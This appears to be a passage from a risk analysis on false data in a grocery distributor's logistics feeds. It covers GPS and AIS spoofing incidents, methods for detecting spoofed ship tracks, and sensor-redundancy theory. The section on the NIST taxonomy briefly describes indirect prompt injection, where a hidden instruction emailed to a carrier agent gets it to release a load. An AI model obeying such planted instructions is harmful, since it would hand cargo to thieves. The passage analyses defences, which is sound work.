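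The Newark driver wanted to hide one truck but also disrupted equipment he had no interest in. A distributor's tracker could lose its signal the same way if a stranger were hiding from a different employer. The "who gains" column should therefore include people who gain from falsifying someone else's data and could accidentally interfere with this feed in the process.

### Ship operators and intruders

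Ship operators can have a large financial incentive to falsify the positions their ships broadcast through the Automatic Identification System (AIS). In May 2020, the US State Department, Treasury and Coast Guard warned the shipping industry that operators evading sanctions switch off AIS or manipulate its data to hide where their ships have been. The 2023 New York Times investigation *Fake Signals and American Insurance* identified tankers that broadcast positions near Japan while satellite images showed them at the Russian oil port of Kozmino. Western sanctions restricted insurance for Russian oil sold above a price cap, so an operator that hid a stop there could keep insurance it might otherwise lose.

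A ship carrying frozen food seldom has this motive, but the tanker's false track can still affect the food's importer because it enters the same commercial data that software uses to estimate how many ships are waiting off a port. The distributor should record the motive for every ship in the feed, including those that carry none of its goods.

Outsiders belong in the register too. On August 21 and 24, 2026, American officials boarded two foreign-flagged ships bound for the United States, after signs that hackers had entered their networks. The Coast Guard and the FBI confirmed the operation in September. *Two US-bound vessels apparently compromised by hackers, US officials say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, noted that the FBI described two boardings while the Coast Guard mentioned only the first. The Coast Guard said in a statement that it had no reports of operational disruption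 or danger to crews (quoted in Greig, 2026, *Coast Guard, FBI boarded tanker after attack by ‘foreign cyber actors’*).

Other accounts of the oil tanker *VL Prosperity* are more alarming. Iran's Mehr news agency, citing an unnamed crew member, reported that hackers had cut the ship's communications for 30 hours and interfered with its engine. In October, unnamed US officials told Bloomberg that investigators had found evidence of temporary access to the propulsion system, according to gCaptain's *Hackers Breached Propulsion System of US-Bound Oil Tanker* (2026). They did not know what the intruders could have controlled. Four days later, Martin (2026) overlooked the Bloomberg report when writing in *The VL Prosperity Breach* that claims about propulsion came only from Iranian state media. Officials have confirmed the network breach, but the claims that hackers reached the engine come from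 anonymous sources.

None of these accounts describes a falsified position, cargo record or arrival time. The case is still a reason to add an unknown intruder to the ship-position row and to reconsider the independent source. If the captain's emailed arrival time travels over the same network as the ship's other data, an intruder might be able to change both. The port terminal's berthing record does not have that weakness. The concern extends beyond the two ships, as gCaptain reported that by September US agencies were tracking cyber threats against nearly 20 vessels worldwide.

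### Why a border around the system is not enough

Apart from the hackers, nearly everyone in these cases had a legitimate role. The Chicago drivers had contracts to deliver for Amazon, ten of the twelve Jakarta suspects had registered accounts, and a tanker's operator is supposed to run its AIS unit. Passwords and firewalls keep strangers out, but these people could supply false data through the access their work gave them.

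Many also stood to gain only a little each time: a $15 delivery, a $14 bonus or an afternoon without the boss watching. A company that looks only for people with a large motive will miss them. Small gains can add up. Police in Central Java caught eight drivers who had earned at least 6 billion rupiah, about $418,000, from fake Grab rides, according to the South China Morning Post.

Treating every driver as a suspect would be a mistake. Most are honest, and when a system sends work to the nearest phone, they lose jobs to those who fake their location. Scanning every truck at the gate checks its position without accusing anyone.

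### Ranking the feeds

The distributor cannot check every feed equally well, so it estimates what false values in each one would cost per year. It multiplies the cost per day by the number of days until staff fix the problem and by the number of incidents it expects in a year. The figures here are invented.

| Feed | Cost per day | Days until put right | Cost of one incident | Incidents a year | Cost per year |
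|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Container temperature log | $80,000 | 1 | $80,000 | 0.5 | $40,000 |
| Carrier calls and emails | $70,000 | 1 | $70,000 | 0.5 | $35,000 |
| Supplier shipping notices | $1,000 | 30 | $30,000 | 1 | $30,000 |
| Past delivery times | $200 | 120 | $24,000 | 0.2 | $4,800 |
| Warehouse stock record | $400 | 45 | $18,000 | 4 | $72,000 |
| Ship positions | $2,500 | 2 | $5,000 | 3 | $15,000 |
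| Shop orders | $600 | 7 | $4,200 | 6 | $25,200 |
| Truck positions | $1,200 | 0.25 | $300 | 200 | $60,000 |

Truck positions rank last by cost per incident but second by cost per year. The 200 incidents correspond to four drivers each misreporting their position once a week for 50 weeks. Past delivery times rank lower by cost per year than by cost per incident, because tampering with them is expensive but, on these assumptions, rare.

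The distributor uses the ranking by cost per incident to decide where software should not act alone, so a carrier's email should not be enough to release a $70,000 load. It uses the ranking by yearly cost to decide where routine checks will pay for themselves. The distributor counts its stock every 90 days, so an error goes undetected for 45 days on average. Counting every 30 days would cut that to 15 days and reduce the yearly cost from $72,000 to $24,000, which is worthwhile if the extra counts cost less than $48,000 a year.

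Some incident rates are more reliable than others. The distributor can estimate the rate for trucks by comparing positions with gate scans, but it has no such history for thieves who impersonate carriers. If that happened twice a year instead of once in two years, the yearly cost would be $140,000 and the feed would rank first by cost. A low guess is therefore a poor reason to leave an expensive, irreversible decision unprotected. The distributor also puts the temperature log at the top regardless of its estimated cost, because spoiled food can make people ill.

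### Where the NIST taxonomy fits

Security teams often classify attacks on AI with a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its 2025 edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, separates predictive AI, such as a demand forecast, from generative AI, such as a language model. For predictive systems, the main classes of attack are poisoning, *evasion* (manipulating an input to a finished model) and privacy attacks (extracting information about the model or its data). For generative systems, the taxonomy adds *prompt injection*, in which instructions in the text a model reads change its behaviour.

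Two rows of the register fit the taxonomy well. Tampering with past delivery times is data poisoning. Emailing the carrier agent a hidden instruction to release a load is indirect prompt injection, "indirect" because the attacker places the instruction in material the agent reads while working. In both cases, the defender can use the taxonomy to find research on the right problem.

A false truck position fits these attack classes less well. Evasion is the nearest, since the false data arrives after training. But a typical evasion attack exploits a weakness in the model, for instance by altering a picture so slightly that a person sees no change while the model misidentifies it. Dispatch software that receives a false position correctly calculates which truck is nearest from the positions it has, and a model trained to resist altered inputs would send the same truck. The remedy is a gate scan,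 which is outside the model. Likewise, a carrier's clerk who gives the agent a false departure time has not injected an instruction, and the agent interprets the message correctly even though the time in it is wrong.

The taxonomy also classifies attackers by their goals, such as making the AI system unavailable, causing wrong outputs or extracting private data. The Newark driver wasn't trying to do any of these things to the landing system. Because the taxonomy covers attacks, it has no class for a worker who forgets to scan a pallet, although that mistake can leave a shelf empty just as theft can. The term "supply chain attack" can also mislead a logistics company, because NIST uses it for attacks on the software, models and data that go into an AI system, not on the transport of goods.

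The distributor can add a column for the NIST class and fill it in for the feeds where it helps, mainly past delivery times and the agent's calls and emails. For the other feeds, the independent-source column is more useful for choosing a defence.

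## What satellite navigation interference has done to shipping

The grocery distributor's register allows two days to correct a false ship position, but real interference has lasted from under an hour to most of a year. Ships' crews and coastguards have documented much of what happened at sea, but the effects on companies waiting for cargo are harder to trace.

### The Black Sea, 2017

On 22 June 2017, the US Maritime Administration (MARAD) alerted shipping to GPS interference in the north-eastern Black Sea, following a report from a ship near the Russian port of Novorossiysk. The alert, *2017-005A-Black Sea-GPS Interference* (MARAD, 2017), stated that the incident "has not been confirmed". According to *Mass GPS Spoofing Attack in Black Sea* (Goward, 2017), the ship's receiver had been losing its signal, then displayed a position 25 nautical miles from the true one while indicating accuracy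 to within 100 metres.

MARAD issued a fuller advisory in September, which the RNT Foundation's *US MARAD* (2017) reproduces. By then, more than 20 other vessels in the area had reported the same interference, including an incorrect signal. Outside the government, Todd Humphreys, who directs the Radionavigation Laboratory at the University of Texas at Austin, reviewed a captain's account and photographs and said they pointed "strongly to a spoofing attack". Ships' logs showed positions jumping around the sea and to a nearby Russian airport, according to the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Black Sea Spoofing*.

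Estimates of the number of ships affected differ. S&P Global Platts (2019) reported that the RNT Foundation, which Goward heads and which campaigns for backups to GPS, put the number in the hundreds. The official figure is probably too low because it covers only ships that reported a problem, but the foundation has a reason to emphasize the scale. None of these accounts mentions an accident or a cost. The interference continued after 2017. *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues, 2026) reports signs of it on 902 to 2,297 vessels in the Black Sea in the winter of 2024–25.

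### The grounding of the *MSC Antonia*

On 10 May 2025, the container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground near the Eliza Shoals, close to the Saudi port of Jeddah. The 304-metre ship belongs to the fleet of Mediterranean Shipping Company (MSC), the world's largest container line. A day earlier, UK Maritime Trade Operations (UKMTO), a British office that collects reports from merchant ships, had warned of interference between Jeddah and Port Sudan. The interference had disrupted several vessels for up to several hours and forced them to use backup methods, according to The Maritime Executive's *MSC Containership Aground in Red Sea is a Possible Victim* (2025).

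The maritime data firm Windward soon called spoofing the likely cause of the MSC Antonia's grounding (Schuler, 2025, *GPS Spoofing Suspected in Containership's Grounding Near Jeddah Port*). Pole Star Global, another maritime data firm, agreed two days later (Schuler, 2025, *Pole Star Confirms GPS Interference Caused MSC ANTONIA Grounding*). Pole Star's analyst used the word "jamming" but described spoofing.

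There is strong evidence that the *MSC Antonia* encountered interference. Other ships had reported it, and the ship's own AIS track jumped around, at one point to about 80 kilometres inland, according to Maritime Risk International's *Spoofing grounding* (2025). Raymaker and colleagues also found that other ships had appeared on the same false straight line four months earlier.

The evidence that interference caused the grounding is weaker. An AIS track can show that a receiver calculated a false position, but not whether the officers believed it or what they did next. Anna Raymaker wrote in an article republished by Georgia Tech (2026) that the jumps disoriented the crew, but she cited no official investigation. Shipwreck Log's *MSC Antonia* reported in May 2025 that the cause was under investigation. Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing*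 noted that MSC had not publicly confirmed spoofing. The shipowners' association BIMCO says only that a container ship "allegedly" ran aground after spoofing.

Other explanations therefore remain possible. The officers may have made a navigation error unrelated to GPS, or equipment on board may have failed. The officers may also have received a false position and missed other signs that the ship was near a shoal, in which case both the interference and the watchkeeping would have contributed.

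An investigation of a near-grounding on Australia's Great Barrier Reef shows how a fault can look like an attack. One of a ship's three GPS units began giving wrong positions, probably because of a faulty antenna, and the error appeared on the electronic chart, the radars and AIS. The ship came within 200 metres of a reef that it would normally have passed at 1,500 metres, according to gCaptain's *Near Grounding Incident in Great Barrier Reef Attributed to GPS Malfunction*. A fault on one ship would not explain the other reports from the Red Sea, but a similar fault could have added to the *MSC Antonia*'s problems.

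Accounts of the damage and delay also differ. Raymaker describes a salvage operation of more than five weeks and millions of dollars in damage. Lloyd's List reported in *MSC ship sails through Bab el Mandeb for first time* that the *MSC Antonia* left Jeddah on 19 June, 40 days after the grounding. A satellite image from 16 June showed a container ship of the same size at a berth there. The *MSC Antonia* was therefore out of service for more than five weeks, but probably spent some of that time in port rather than aground. It later sailed at about 18 knots, which Lloyd's List took as a sign that it had no significant damage.

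The grounding also affected cargo owners. The ship could carry the equivalent of 6,969 twenty-foot containers, and its cargo included temperature-sensitive goods, according to the claims firm WK Webster (2025). In *New Casualty*, another claims firm, W.E. Cox, expected delays, lost and damaged cargo, and possibly a declaration of *general average*. Under that rule of maritime law, everyone with cargo on board shares certain costs of saving the ship, so an importer may have to pay even if its container is unharmed.

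### An hour off Long Beach

Late on 29 January 2026, seven ships approaching the Port of Long Beach from the west told the local traffic service that they had lost GPS. Aircraft and fixed monitoring stations on land recorded problems within the same hour, according to *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping* (Haley and Goward, 2026). The disruption spanned more than 100 miles. One container ship's AIS track briefly showed a speed above 100 knots, and another vessel stopped transmitting AIS for nearly an hour. The largest jumps lasted only a few minutes, the weather was clear, and every ship reached port safely.

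The official explanation came six days later, when the minutes of the local harbor safety committee recorded that Coast Guard staff and their partners had identified "a GPS testing event as the likely cause". Haley and Goward named a particular test at a nearby military range but acknowledged that the data did not make this certain. The Coast Guard publishes a monthly schedule of GPS tests, but Haley and Goward suggested that many mariners may not have known about this one.

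### The Strait of Hormuz in 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and satellite navigation across the Persian Gulf soon became unreliable. Ships' screens showed tankers circling over dry land and container ships passing through a nuclear power plant, according to Scientific American's *Why ships in the Strait of Hormuz can’t trust their navigation screens*. Crews in the Strait of Hormuz had already been periodically steering by eye since at least June 2025. An EU naval information centre, MSCIO (2025), also noted disruptions there and in the Red Sea that September.

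Scientific American reported that thousands of vessels experienced interference in the first two weeks of the war. In the same month, the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Hundreds of Ships in Middle East Struggle Against GNSS Interference* (2026) put the number at about 1,000. Neither explains how the ships were counted, and a two-week total can be much higher than a single-day count.

The interference continued into the autumn. On 24 September, the Joint Maritime Information Center, a naval office that advises merchant ships, described it as recurring (JMIC (2026)). Its 12 November update, JMIC (2026), reported that interference had increased in the Gulf and persisted in the strait. Five days later, Harding (2026) reported in *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* that it was affecting up to 1,000 ships a day.

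It is less clear who was responsible. Humphreys told Scientific American that he was "quite certain" Iran was doing the spoofing. According to his laboratory, interference probably came from both sides, with Gulf states perhaps trying to divert Iranian drones. These views are compatible if several countries transmitted false signals, but they are an expert's inferences, not findings from an investigation.

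No one can separate the harm done by the interference from the harm done by the war. Gidron (2026), in *Q1 2026 Risk Report*, counted more than 800 vessels stranded by the closure of the strait. Ships also faced missiles, drones, possible mines and a naval blockade, and JMIC recorded 181 incidents between the start of March and 12 November. Interference adds a danger of its own because affected ships broadcast false positions over AIS, so a captain who can work out where their own ship is may still not know where the others are. The strait is only 21 miles wide at its narrowest, and 130 to 150 ships use it on a normal day.

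### False positions in commercial data

The *MSC Antonia*'s false position appeared in news reports within days. Riviera's *MSC box ship grounds in apparent GPS jamming incident* used AIS data to place the stranded ship about 100 nautical miles south of Jeddah. WK Webster placed it about 20 nautical miles north-west of the port. A cargo owner who relied on the AIS position would have looked for the ship more than 100 nautical miles from where it was.

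The ship's previous port was also uncertain. The Maritime Executive noted that AIS tracking showed a stop at Port Sudan, while MSC's published schedule had the ship sailing between two Saudi ports. W.E. Cox reported that it had come from Port Said in Egypt. Raymaker and colleagues found false tracks near Port Sudan, so the stop there may never have happened. A false port call can mislead an arrival model and, if the port is in a country under sanctions, prompt a bank or insurer to question a legitimate shipment.

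Interference can make arrival predictions wrong by days. Windward found that the average jump in an affected ship's reported position grew from 600 kilometres in late 2024 to 6,300 kilometres in early 2025. For the prawn ship, which sails at 14 knots, a 600-kilometre jump directly away from port would add about 23 hours to the predicted arrival, and a 6,300-kilometre jump would add about ten days. A planner could mistake a one-day delay for the result of bad weather, but would probably question a sudden ten-day delay. Software that accepts the false position would move the dock crew and trucks to the new date.

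False positions can also distort estimates of port congestion, because software often measures a queue by counting the ships in an anchorage. Suppose 60 ships are waiting at a port that handles 12 a day. The queue will take five days to clear, but if interference makes 24 of the ships appear elsewhere, the software will count 36 and predict a three-day wait. Trucks sent to meet a ship at the back of the queue will then arrive two days early. If false signals instead make passing ships appear in the anchorage, the software will overestimate the wait.

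Many ships also switch off AIS, which makes oil flows through Hormuz harder to estimate. In June, *Ships Told They Can Use South Hormuz Route With Signals On* (Soon and Longley, 2026) reported new guidance that ships could consider using the southern route with their signals on. By November, JMIC was warning that Iranian forces were putting pressure particularly on ships with AIS on, which gave crews a reason to turn it off. Published counts of ships crossing the strait therefore vary with the method, as the table shows. In 2025, about 138 ships a day normally crossed.

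| Period in 2026 | What the count covers | Crossings a day |
|---|---|---|
| Week to 7 August | Ships visible on AIS (UKMTO) | About 6 |
| 16 September | Ships with and without AIS (Windward) | 12, only 1 of them with AIS |
| Four days to 24 September | US naval data (JMIC) | About 30 |
| 8–11 November | Ships without US assistance, from tracking data (JMIC) | Single to low double digits |
| 8–11 November | Ships with US assistance (JMIC) | About 34 |

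The August figure comes from UKMTO's *Voluntary Reporting Area Overview* (2026), which put traffic at about 4% of the pre-war average and labelled the data as derived from AIS alone. The two November figures cover different ships, so the gap between them doesn't measure error. Together they suggest that traffic was roughly 30% of normal. An importer who mistook the tracking figure for total traffic would have estimated it at a tenth of normal or less.

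Such gaps can hide a lot of oil. On 16 September, three crude tankers of the largest class entered the Gulf empty without broadcasting AIS, and Windward expected them to leave loaded by the same route (*Strait of Hormuz*, 2026). Each can carry about two million barrels, so a forecast based only on AIS could have missed about six million. Satellite images can fill some of these gaps, but the number of crossings they detect depends on when they are taken. Windward detected more hidden crossings on 28 July because it had timed its images to catch them, and it warned readers not to treat the increase as a rise in traffic.

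No trader, port or carrier has publicly described a purchase, booking or trade that went wrong because interference gave a ship a false position. The closest public account is *GNSS Interference* (2026) by Lloyd's List Intelligence, which sells ship-tracking data. The account describes false live and historical positions, voyage records with port calls that never happened, and poor planning of fuel deliveries and ship servicing. The company responded by adding interference warnings to its product for all subscribers. But it does not name a customer or describe a specific decision, and it has an interest in presenting the problem as serious because it sells a remedy.

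The freight forwarder Kuehne+Nagel also used tracking data to tell customers about the grounding. Its *Container vessel MSC Antonia runs aground in the Red Sea* correctly describes the ship as stationary near Jeddah. This confirms that tracking data reaches shippers, but not that false positions led them to make bad decisions.

The lack of a public case is weak evidence that no harm occurred. A company has little reason to publicize a bad booking, and it may blame a late truck on the port without checking the ship's track. S&P Global Platts asked shipowners about interference in the eastern Mediterranean in 2018, and none said they knew of any, even though ships had filed 16 reports that year. But many planners may have avoided serious mistakes by phoning the shipping line. The public record does not show how often either happened.

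### Interference meant for drones and missiles

Most of the ships in these incidents were probably not the target. Drones and missiles often use satellite navigation, so armed forces try to confuse them by jamming or spoofing the signals in areas they might fly through. Civilian receivers in those areas pick up the same interference. Ships are especially vulnerable because many have old receivers, some of which use only GPS and only one of its frequencies.

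Governments may accept this harm to their own economies. Humphreys said that Gulf states would use jamming and spoofing against drones even if it disrupted their own air traffic, ships and delivery drivers, "just like Israel did". Scientific American reported that Israel's spoofing against missiles in 2024 severely disrupted delivery services. In 2019, the head of a maritime risk consultancy told S&P Global Platts that interference around Port Said, at the entrance to the Suez Canal, was a by-product of a military operation that had "nothing to do with the ships".

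The false positions sometimes support this explanation. Off Gaza in the winter of 2024–25, many ships appeared to be at an airport in Jordan at the same time, often during heavy fighting. Anyone trying to mislead a ship's crew would probably not choose an airport. Raymaker and colleagues therefore suggest that the ships picked up signals meant for air defence, but they say AIS data cannot confirm who sent the signals or why.

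Satellite navigation interference can affect every ship in a region at once, including ships that nobody has a reason to target. A ship carrying frozen prawns is as exposed as a tanker on the same route, so a company that expects only targeted attacks will underestimate the risk. Removing an intruder from the company's network will not stop the interference, because the false signal comes from outside the network. Another ship's AIS position is a poor substitute for the one that failed, because the same interference can affect both ships.

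The duration of interference can also differ greatly from what the company planned for. JMIC's update of 12 November came 257 days after the start of the Iran war. If the distributor's ships used that route and false positions cost the estimated $2,500 every day, the total would be $642,500, more than eight times what the most expensive incident in its register cost. In practice, the daily cost would fall as staff learned to distrust the feed, but only if they had another way to schedule deliveries.

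When interference affects a whole region, other people notice it, which helps the defender. UKMTO warned of interference in the Red Sea a day before the *MSC Antonia* ran aground, and the US Coast Guard publishes its test schedule in advance. The distributor can subscribe to these notices and mark all ship positions from an affected area as doubtful, even those that look normal. It can then require a planner to confirm an arrival date with the port or shipping line before the software buys replacement stock.

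## Checking whether a reported ship position is real

Official notices warn the grocery distributor about whole areas, but its software acts on individual ships, and interference can start before anyone issues a notice. Much of the evidence of a false position is in the ship's track, because a cargo ship is slow and a false signal will often put it somewhere it could not have reached since its last report.

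Raymaker and colleagues built a detection method on this fact and applied it to the AIS broadcasts of more than 367,000 ships from late November 2024 to early February 2025. Their software first checks each ship individually for impossible movement, then checks whether the reported positions of nearby ships jumped at the same time.

### Testing one ship's movement

Suppose the prawn ship is sailing at 14 knots and reports its position every three minutes. It covers about 1.3 kilometres between reports. If the next report places it 40 kilometres away, it would have had to travel at 800 kilometres an hour, or about 430 knots, which is close to an airliner's speed.

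The software makes this comparison with a *Kalman filter*, a standard navigation method that combines predictions with measurements. The filter assumes that the ship keeps its speed and heading, and predicts where it will be at the next report. It then estimates a position between the prediction and the report, closer to whichever has the smaller expected error. The weights depend on the squares of the errors, so if predictions are typically off by 100 metres and reports by 200, the prediction gets four times the weight. With those weights, if the filter predicts that the ship will be 1,300 metres along its course and the ship reports 1,500 metres, the estimate is 1,340 metres. The next prediction starts from that estimate.

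The software looks for false positions by measuring the gap between the predicted and reported positions. Raymaker and colleagues flag a report if the gap is over 5 kilometres, the implied speed is over 60 knots, or the position is on land, with a margin of 1 kilometre along the coast. The prawn ship's jump fails the distance and speed tests, and would also fail the land test if the false position were at an airport.

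These limits are deliberately loose. Large container ships have design speeds of about 19 to 25 knots, and fast patrol boats reach 35 to 45. Ordinary GPS and AIS errors can reach hundreds of metres, so a limit of 1 or 2 kilometres would flag more harmless errors. Even at 5 kilometres, 36% of ships in the unfiltered data had at least one report beyond the limit, so a single such report is weak evidence of spoofing.

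The software therefore checks whether the problem lasts. It records an *episode* only when at least 70% of the readings in a 30-minute window fail a test, or 21 out of 30 at one reading a minute. The episode ends after two hours without a failure. This rule would probably have missed much of the interference off Long Beach in January 2026, where the largest jumps lasted only a few minutes. A distributor can accept this, because a few minutes of false positions need not change a delivery date if its software also waits before rebooking trucks.

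Predictions get worse as the time between reports grows, so the filter restarts after any gap of more than seven minutes. A simpler check, based on the ship's top speed, still works after a long gap. If the prawn ship has 1,400 nautical miles left and a top speed of 20 knots, it cannot reach port in less than 70 hours. An AIS report that puts it at the quay tomorrow is false or belongs to another ship.

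### Looking for other ships that jumped

Impossible movement shows that something is wrong with a track but not what caused it. The ship's transmitter may be faulty, or its operator may be self-spoofing. Two ships may be using the same identity number, so the software joins their real tracks into one and a single ship seems to jump between two places. Regional interference differs from these because it affects many ships at once.

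For each episode, the software draws a line between the last normal position before it and the first normal position after it. Where lines from different ships cross, the ships may have a common problem. The software groups nearby crossings, using a minimum of five crossings and a radius of 50 kilometres, which roughly matches the area that one ground transmitter could affect. It also removes ships that never overlap with another in place and time. Groups that recur over several periods become *persistent zones*.

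The researchers also considered what else could produce a false track, and how their method would exclude it.

| Other explanation | Effect on the data | What excludes it |
|---|---|---|
| Solar storm | Errors of tens of metres | The 5-kilometre limit |
| Signals bouncing off nearby surfaces | Errors of up to a few hundred metres | The 5-kilometre limit |
| Jamming | Missing positions | The search for false tracks, not gaps |
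| Faulty receiver or transmitter | False positions from one ship | The need for several ships |
| Two ships using one identity number | One "ship" that leaps between two places | A name, call sign or flag that keeps changing |
| Self-spoofing by one operator | False positions from one ship | The need for several ships |
| Self-spoofing by many operators together | False positions from several ships | The variety of ships, with a median of 30 flags per zone |

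The distributor should check single ships too. Raymaker and colleagues excluded them because they wanted to map regional interference, but the distributor needs to know where its cargo is, and one false track can mislead it just as badly. The number of ships affected still helps the distributor decide whom to ask. When the sanctioned tanker *Hyperion* appeared inland near Vladivostok, other ships on the same route showed nothing unusual, which suggests its operator falsified the position. In such a case the distributor should call the port rather than the crew. If 20 ships jumped together, it can ask the crew as well.

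A data error can make several ships appear to jump together. In *SeaSpoofFinder*, Winkel, Willems and colleagues (2026) applied a similar two-stage method to AIS data from mid-December 2025 to mid-February 2026, requiring at least two ships to jump from the same area to almost exactly the same spot. The method found plausible spoofing in the Baltic, the Black Sea and elsewhere, including on what was probably the Moscow River. But it also flagged many ships around Amsterdam in a pattern that seemed to recur daily, with some appearing to jump as far as Africa. *SeaSpoofFinder* treats these jumps as likely data errors, although they passed both stages. Some errors send several ships "back to port" at once, so their reported positions match even though the ships received no false signal.

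One remedy is to check for such faults before looking for interference. *AIS-Based Maritime GNSS RFI Monitoring With Multi-Vessel Coherence and Communication-Integrity Artifact Mitigation* (2026) describes a system that separates communication faults and single-ship sensor faults from patterns that several ships share. Its developers tested it on about 966 million AIS messages from Korean coastal waters.

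A company that buys AIS data may never see the jumps, because some providers remove implausible positions. Winkel and colleagues chose a feed with as little filtering as possible for this reason. Deleting those positions also removes the warning that the remaining ones may be wrong. The distributor should ask its provider to mark suspicious reports instead of deleting them.

### What the Georgia Tech study found

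Raymaker and colleagues found 17,936 episodes on 2,663 ships, about 0.7% of the ships in the data. The median episode lasted 40 minutes. Just over half of the affected ships had only one episode, while 8% had 20 or more. The second stage produced 31 persistent zones, and the researchers judged that at least 22 of them showed strong evidence of spoofing. Of those 22, 13 matched documented incidents or known spoofing in the region, and nine had a distinctive pattern but no outside confirmation. The other nine of the 31 zones showed weaker signs.

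The match with documented spoofing is reassuring but loose, because a zone could qualify based on earlier spoofing in the same region, even if nobody had reported the particular episodes that the software found. The six East Asian zones qualified partly through earlier reports from China. The researchers also knew which zone they were grading, so their expectations could have influenced the result.

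Some false tracks have a distinctive shape, such as a near-perfect circle or a long straight line. Real ships also sail in circles, for example when fishing. Winkel and colleagues found that the real circles near Haifa were irregular and usually belonged to one ship, while the suspicious ones elsewhere were smooth and shared by several ships.

On 31 December 2024, almost 200 ships in the Gulf of Mexico appeared to jump north–south or east–west at the same time, some across thousands of kilometres. Raymaker and colleagues count this as newly identified spoofing, and the zone is one of the 22. Winkel and colleagues, however, discard jumps that run almost exactly along one axis, because an error in transmitting or decoding a single coordinate can produce them. The Georgia Tech team found the same event in a public American data feed, which makes an error by one data company less likely, but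 the shape of the jumps alone is not enough to establish spoofing.

The number of affected ships is also uncertain. For the Gulf event, the strict count, which includes only ships with a sustained episode, is 13, while counting every ship with at least one suspicious point gives 1,196. A distributor could use the strict count to identify areas of sustained interference and the wider one to choose which tracks to check.

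To look for false alarms, the researchers ran the first stage on 22 of the world's busiest ports, where they knew of no reported spoofing. It flagged fewer than 0.1% of ships at the median port. The highest rate was 0.8%, in Hamburg, where it flagged 11 of 1,373 ships because several ships shared identity numbers. Across all 22 ports, it flagged 89 of about 90,600 ships, counting a ship again at each port it visited.

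This suggests that heavy traffic alone does not trigger many alarms. But the ports were imperfect controls, because they included Hong Kong, and one of the study's own spoofing zones is centred near there. Even when few ships are flagged, most of the alarms could be false if real interference is rare. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot measure how often the method is wrong, because nobody has a list of ships' true positions to check it against.

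The researchers also tested whether the zones depended on their choice of limits. Changing the 5-kilometre limit to anything from 2 to 10 kilometres changed the number of episodes by about a third but left all 31 zones in place. Requiring 90% of readings to fail, instead of 70%, left only 17 of the 31 zones. The zones lie within 17 wider regions, and the software found all of these regions under 13 of the 20 combinations of settings. Except under the two harshest settings, the zones that disappeared had 12 ships or fewer. The busiest zones are therefore not just a product of the chosen settings. But the test cannot show that they are real spoofing, because the researchers compared each new result only with their original one.

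Raymaker and colleagues call their result a lower bound on spoofing worldwide. Their method leaves out small displacements, short episodes, periods in which most readings look normal, and interference that affects only one ship. These exclusions can only reduce the total. But false alarms could inflate it, so the claim is safest for the 13 zones with outside support and weakest for the nine with only suggestive patterns. For the distributor, the exclusions mean that a ship may pass every test and still be reporting a false position.

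The map of zones may be more useful than a judgment about any one ship. Some zones lasted for days or returned repeatedly, and the software had detected sustained interference around Hormuz more than a year before the 2026 war. Raymaker and colleagues suggest publishing risk maps like weather charts. The distributor could then require a second source for the position of every ship in a known zone, without waiting for an official warning.

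### Counting sources that can fail together

Whether a second source is independent depends on what has gone wrong. If each of a ship's three GPS receivers has a 1% chance of a fault on a given day, and the faults are unrelated, the chance that at least two are faulty is about 3 in 10,000. Two receivers that agree are therefore very likely right. In the near-grounding on the Great Barrier Reef, one of three units gave wrong positions, and comparing them could have shown which one was wrong.

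Suppose instead that a counterfeit signal has a 1% chance of reaching the ship each day. All three receivers use that signal and can report the same false position, so the majority is wrong on one day in 100, more than 30 times as often as in the previous case. Having three receivers helps if an antenna breaks, but they count as a single source when checking for spoofing.

Radar, inertial navigation and port berthing records can help check a ship's reported position without a satellite signal. Radar sends out radio pulses and times the echoes from the coast or a buoy. An *inertial navigation* unit measures the ship's acceleration and rotation and uses them to track its movement from a known starting point. A port's berthing record begins with someone seeing the ship at the quay.

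Separate instruments can still fail as independent checks if they share data. On the Great Barrier Reef, the ship's radars also displayed the false GPS position, although their echo from the coast didn't depend on GPS. An inertial unit that regularly corrects itself using GNSS may also adopt a false position. The crew needs to compare GNSS with the raw radar echo or the uncorrected inertial position, because two screens that use the same coordinates will agree even when those coordinates are false.

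The distributor has no radar on the ship, so it must apply the same test to the sources it can get from shore.

| Source | If a false satellite signal reaches the ship | If the operator falsifies the AIS position |
|---|---|---|
| AIS from another vendor | Also wrong | Also wrong |
| Position in the captain's email | Right only if the crew checked it another way | May repeat the falsehood |
| Arrival date from the shipping line | Depends on whether it came from AIS | Depends on whether it came from AIS |
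| Coastal or port radar | Independent, if the port can identify the ship without AIS | Independent, on the same condition |
| Satellite photograph | Independent, but only for the moment it shows | Independent, but only for that moment |
| Terminal's berthing record | Independent, but available only after arrival | Independent, but available only after arrival |

A shipping line and an AIS vendor may give the same arrival date because one copied it from the other. The distributor can find out by asking the line how it calculates the date. If the line uses AIS data, the two dates count as evidence from one source.

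### When a majority is enough

Control engineers have worked out how many false sensors a system can tolerate, a problem called *secure state estimation*. In *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012) proved that the number must be less than half of the sensors. A system with five sensors can tolerate at most two false ones, and a system with four can tolerate at most one. If half the sensors support one position and the other half support another, no calculation can determine which is real because the data fit both equally well.

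Their model has two equations:

*x*<sub>next</sub> = *A* *x*

*y* = *C* *x* + *e*

Here *x* is the true state, such as a ship's position and velocity. The matrix *A* describes how the state changes from one moment to the next, and *C* describes what each sensor measures. The readings are *y*, and *e* is the error in each reading, which is zero if the sensor is reporting correctly and can be any size if it is not.

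A system can tolerate *q* false sensors only if, for every pair of different states, more than 2*q* sensors can tell the two apart at some point during the observation. If only 2*q* could do so, *q* false sensors could support the wrong state while *q* honest ones supported the right one. For almost all systems of this kind, the best possible method can tolerate any number of false sensors below half the total, but no more.

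Ships can be an exception, because some of their instruments do not measure position. Suppose a ship has a GPS receiver, a radar fix, a visual fix from the bridge, a speed log and a compass. Two possible tracks run parallel, 40 kilometres apart, with the same speed and heading. The speed log and compass would give the same readings on both, so only the other three instruments can tell the tracks apart. Most of those three must be correct, so the ship can tolerate one false instrument, whereas it could tolerate two if all five measured position.

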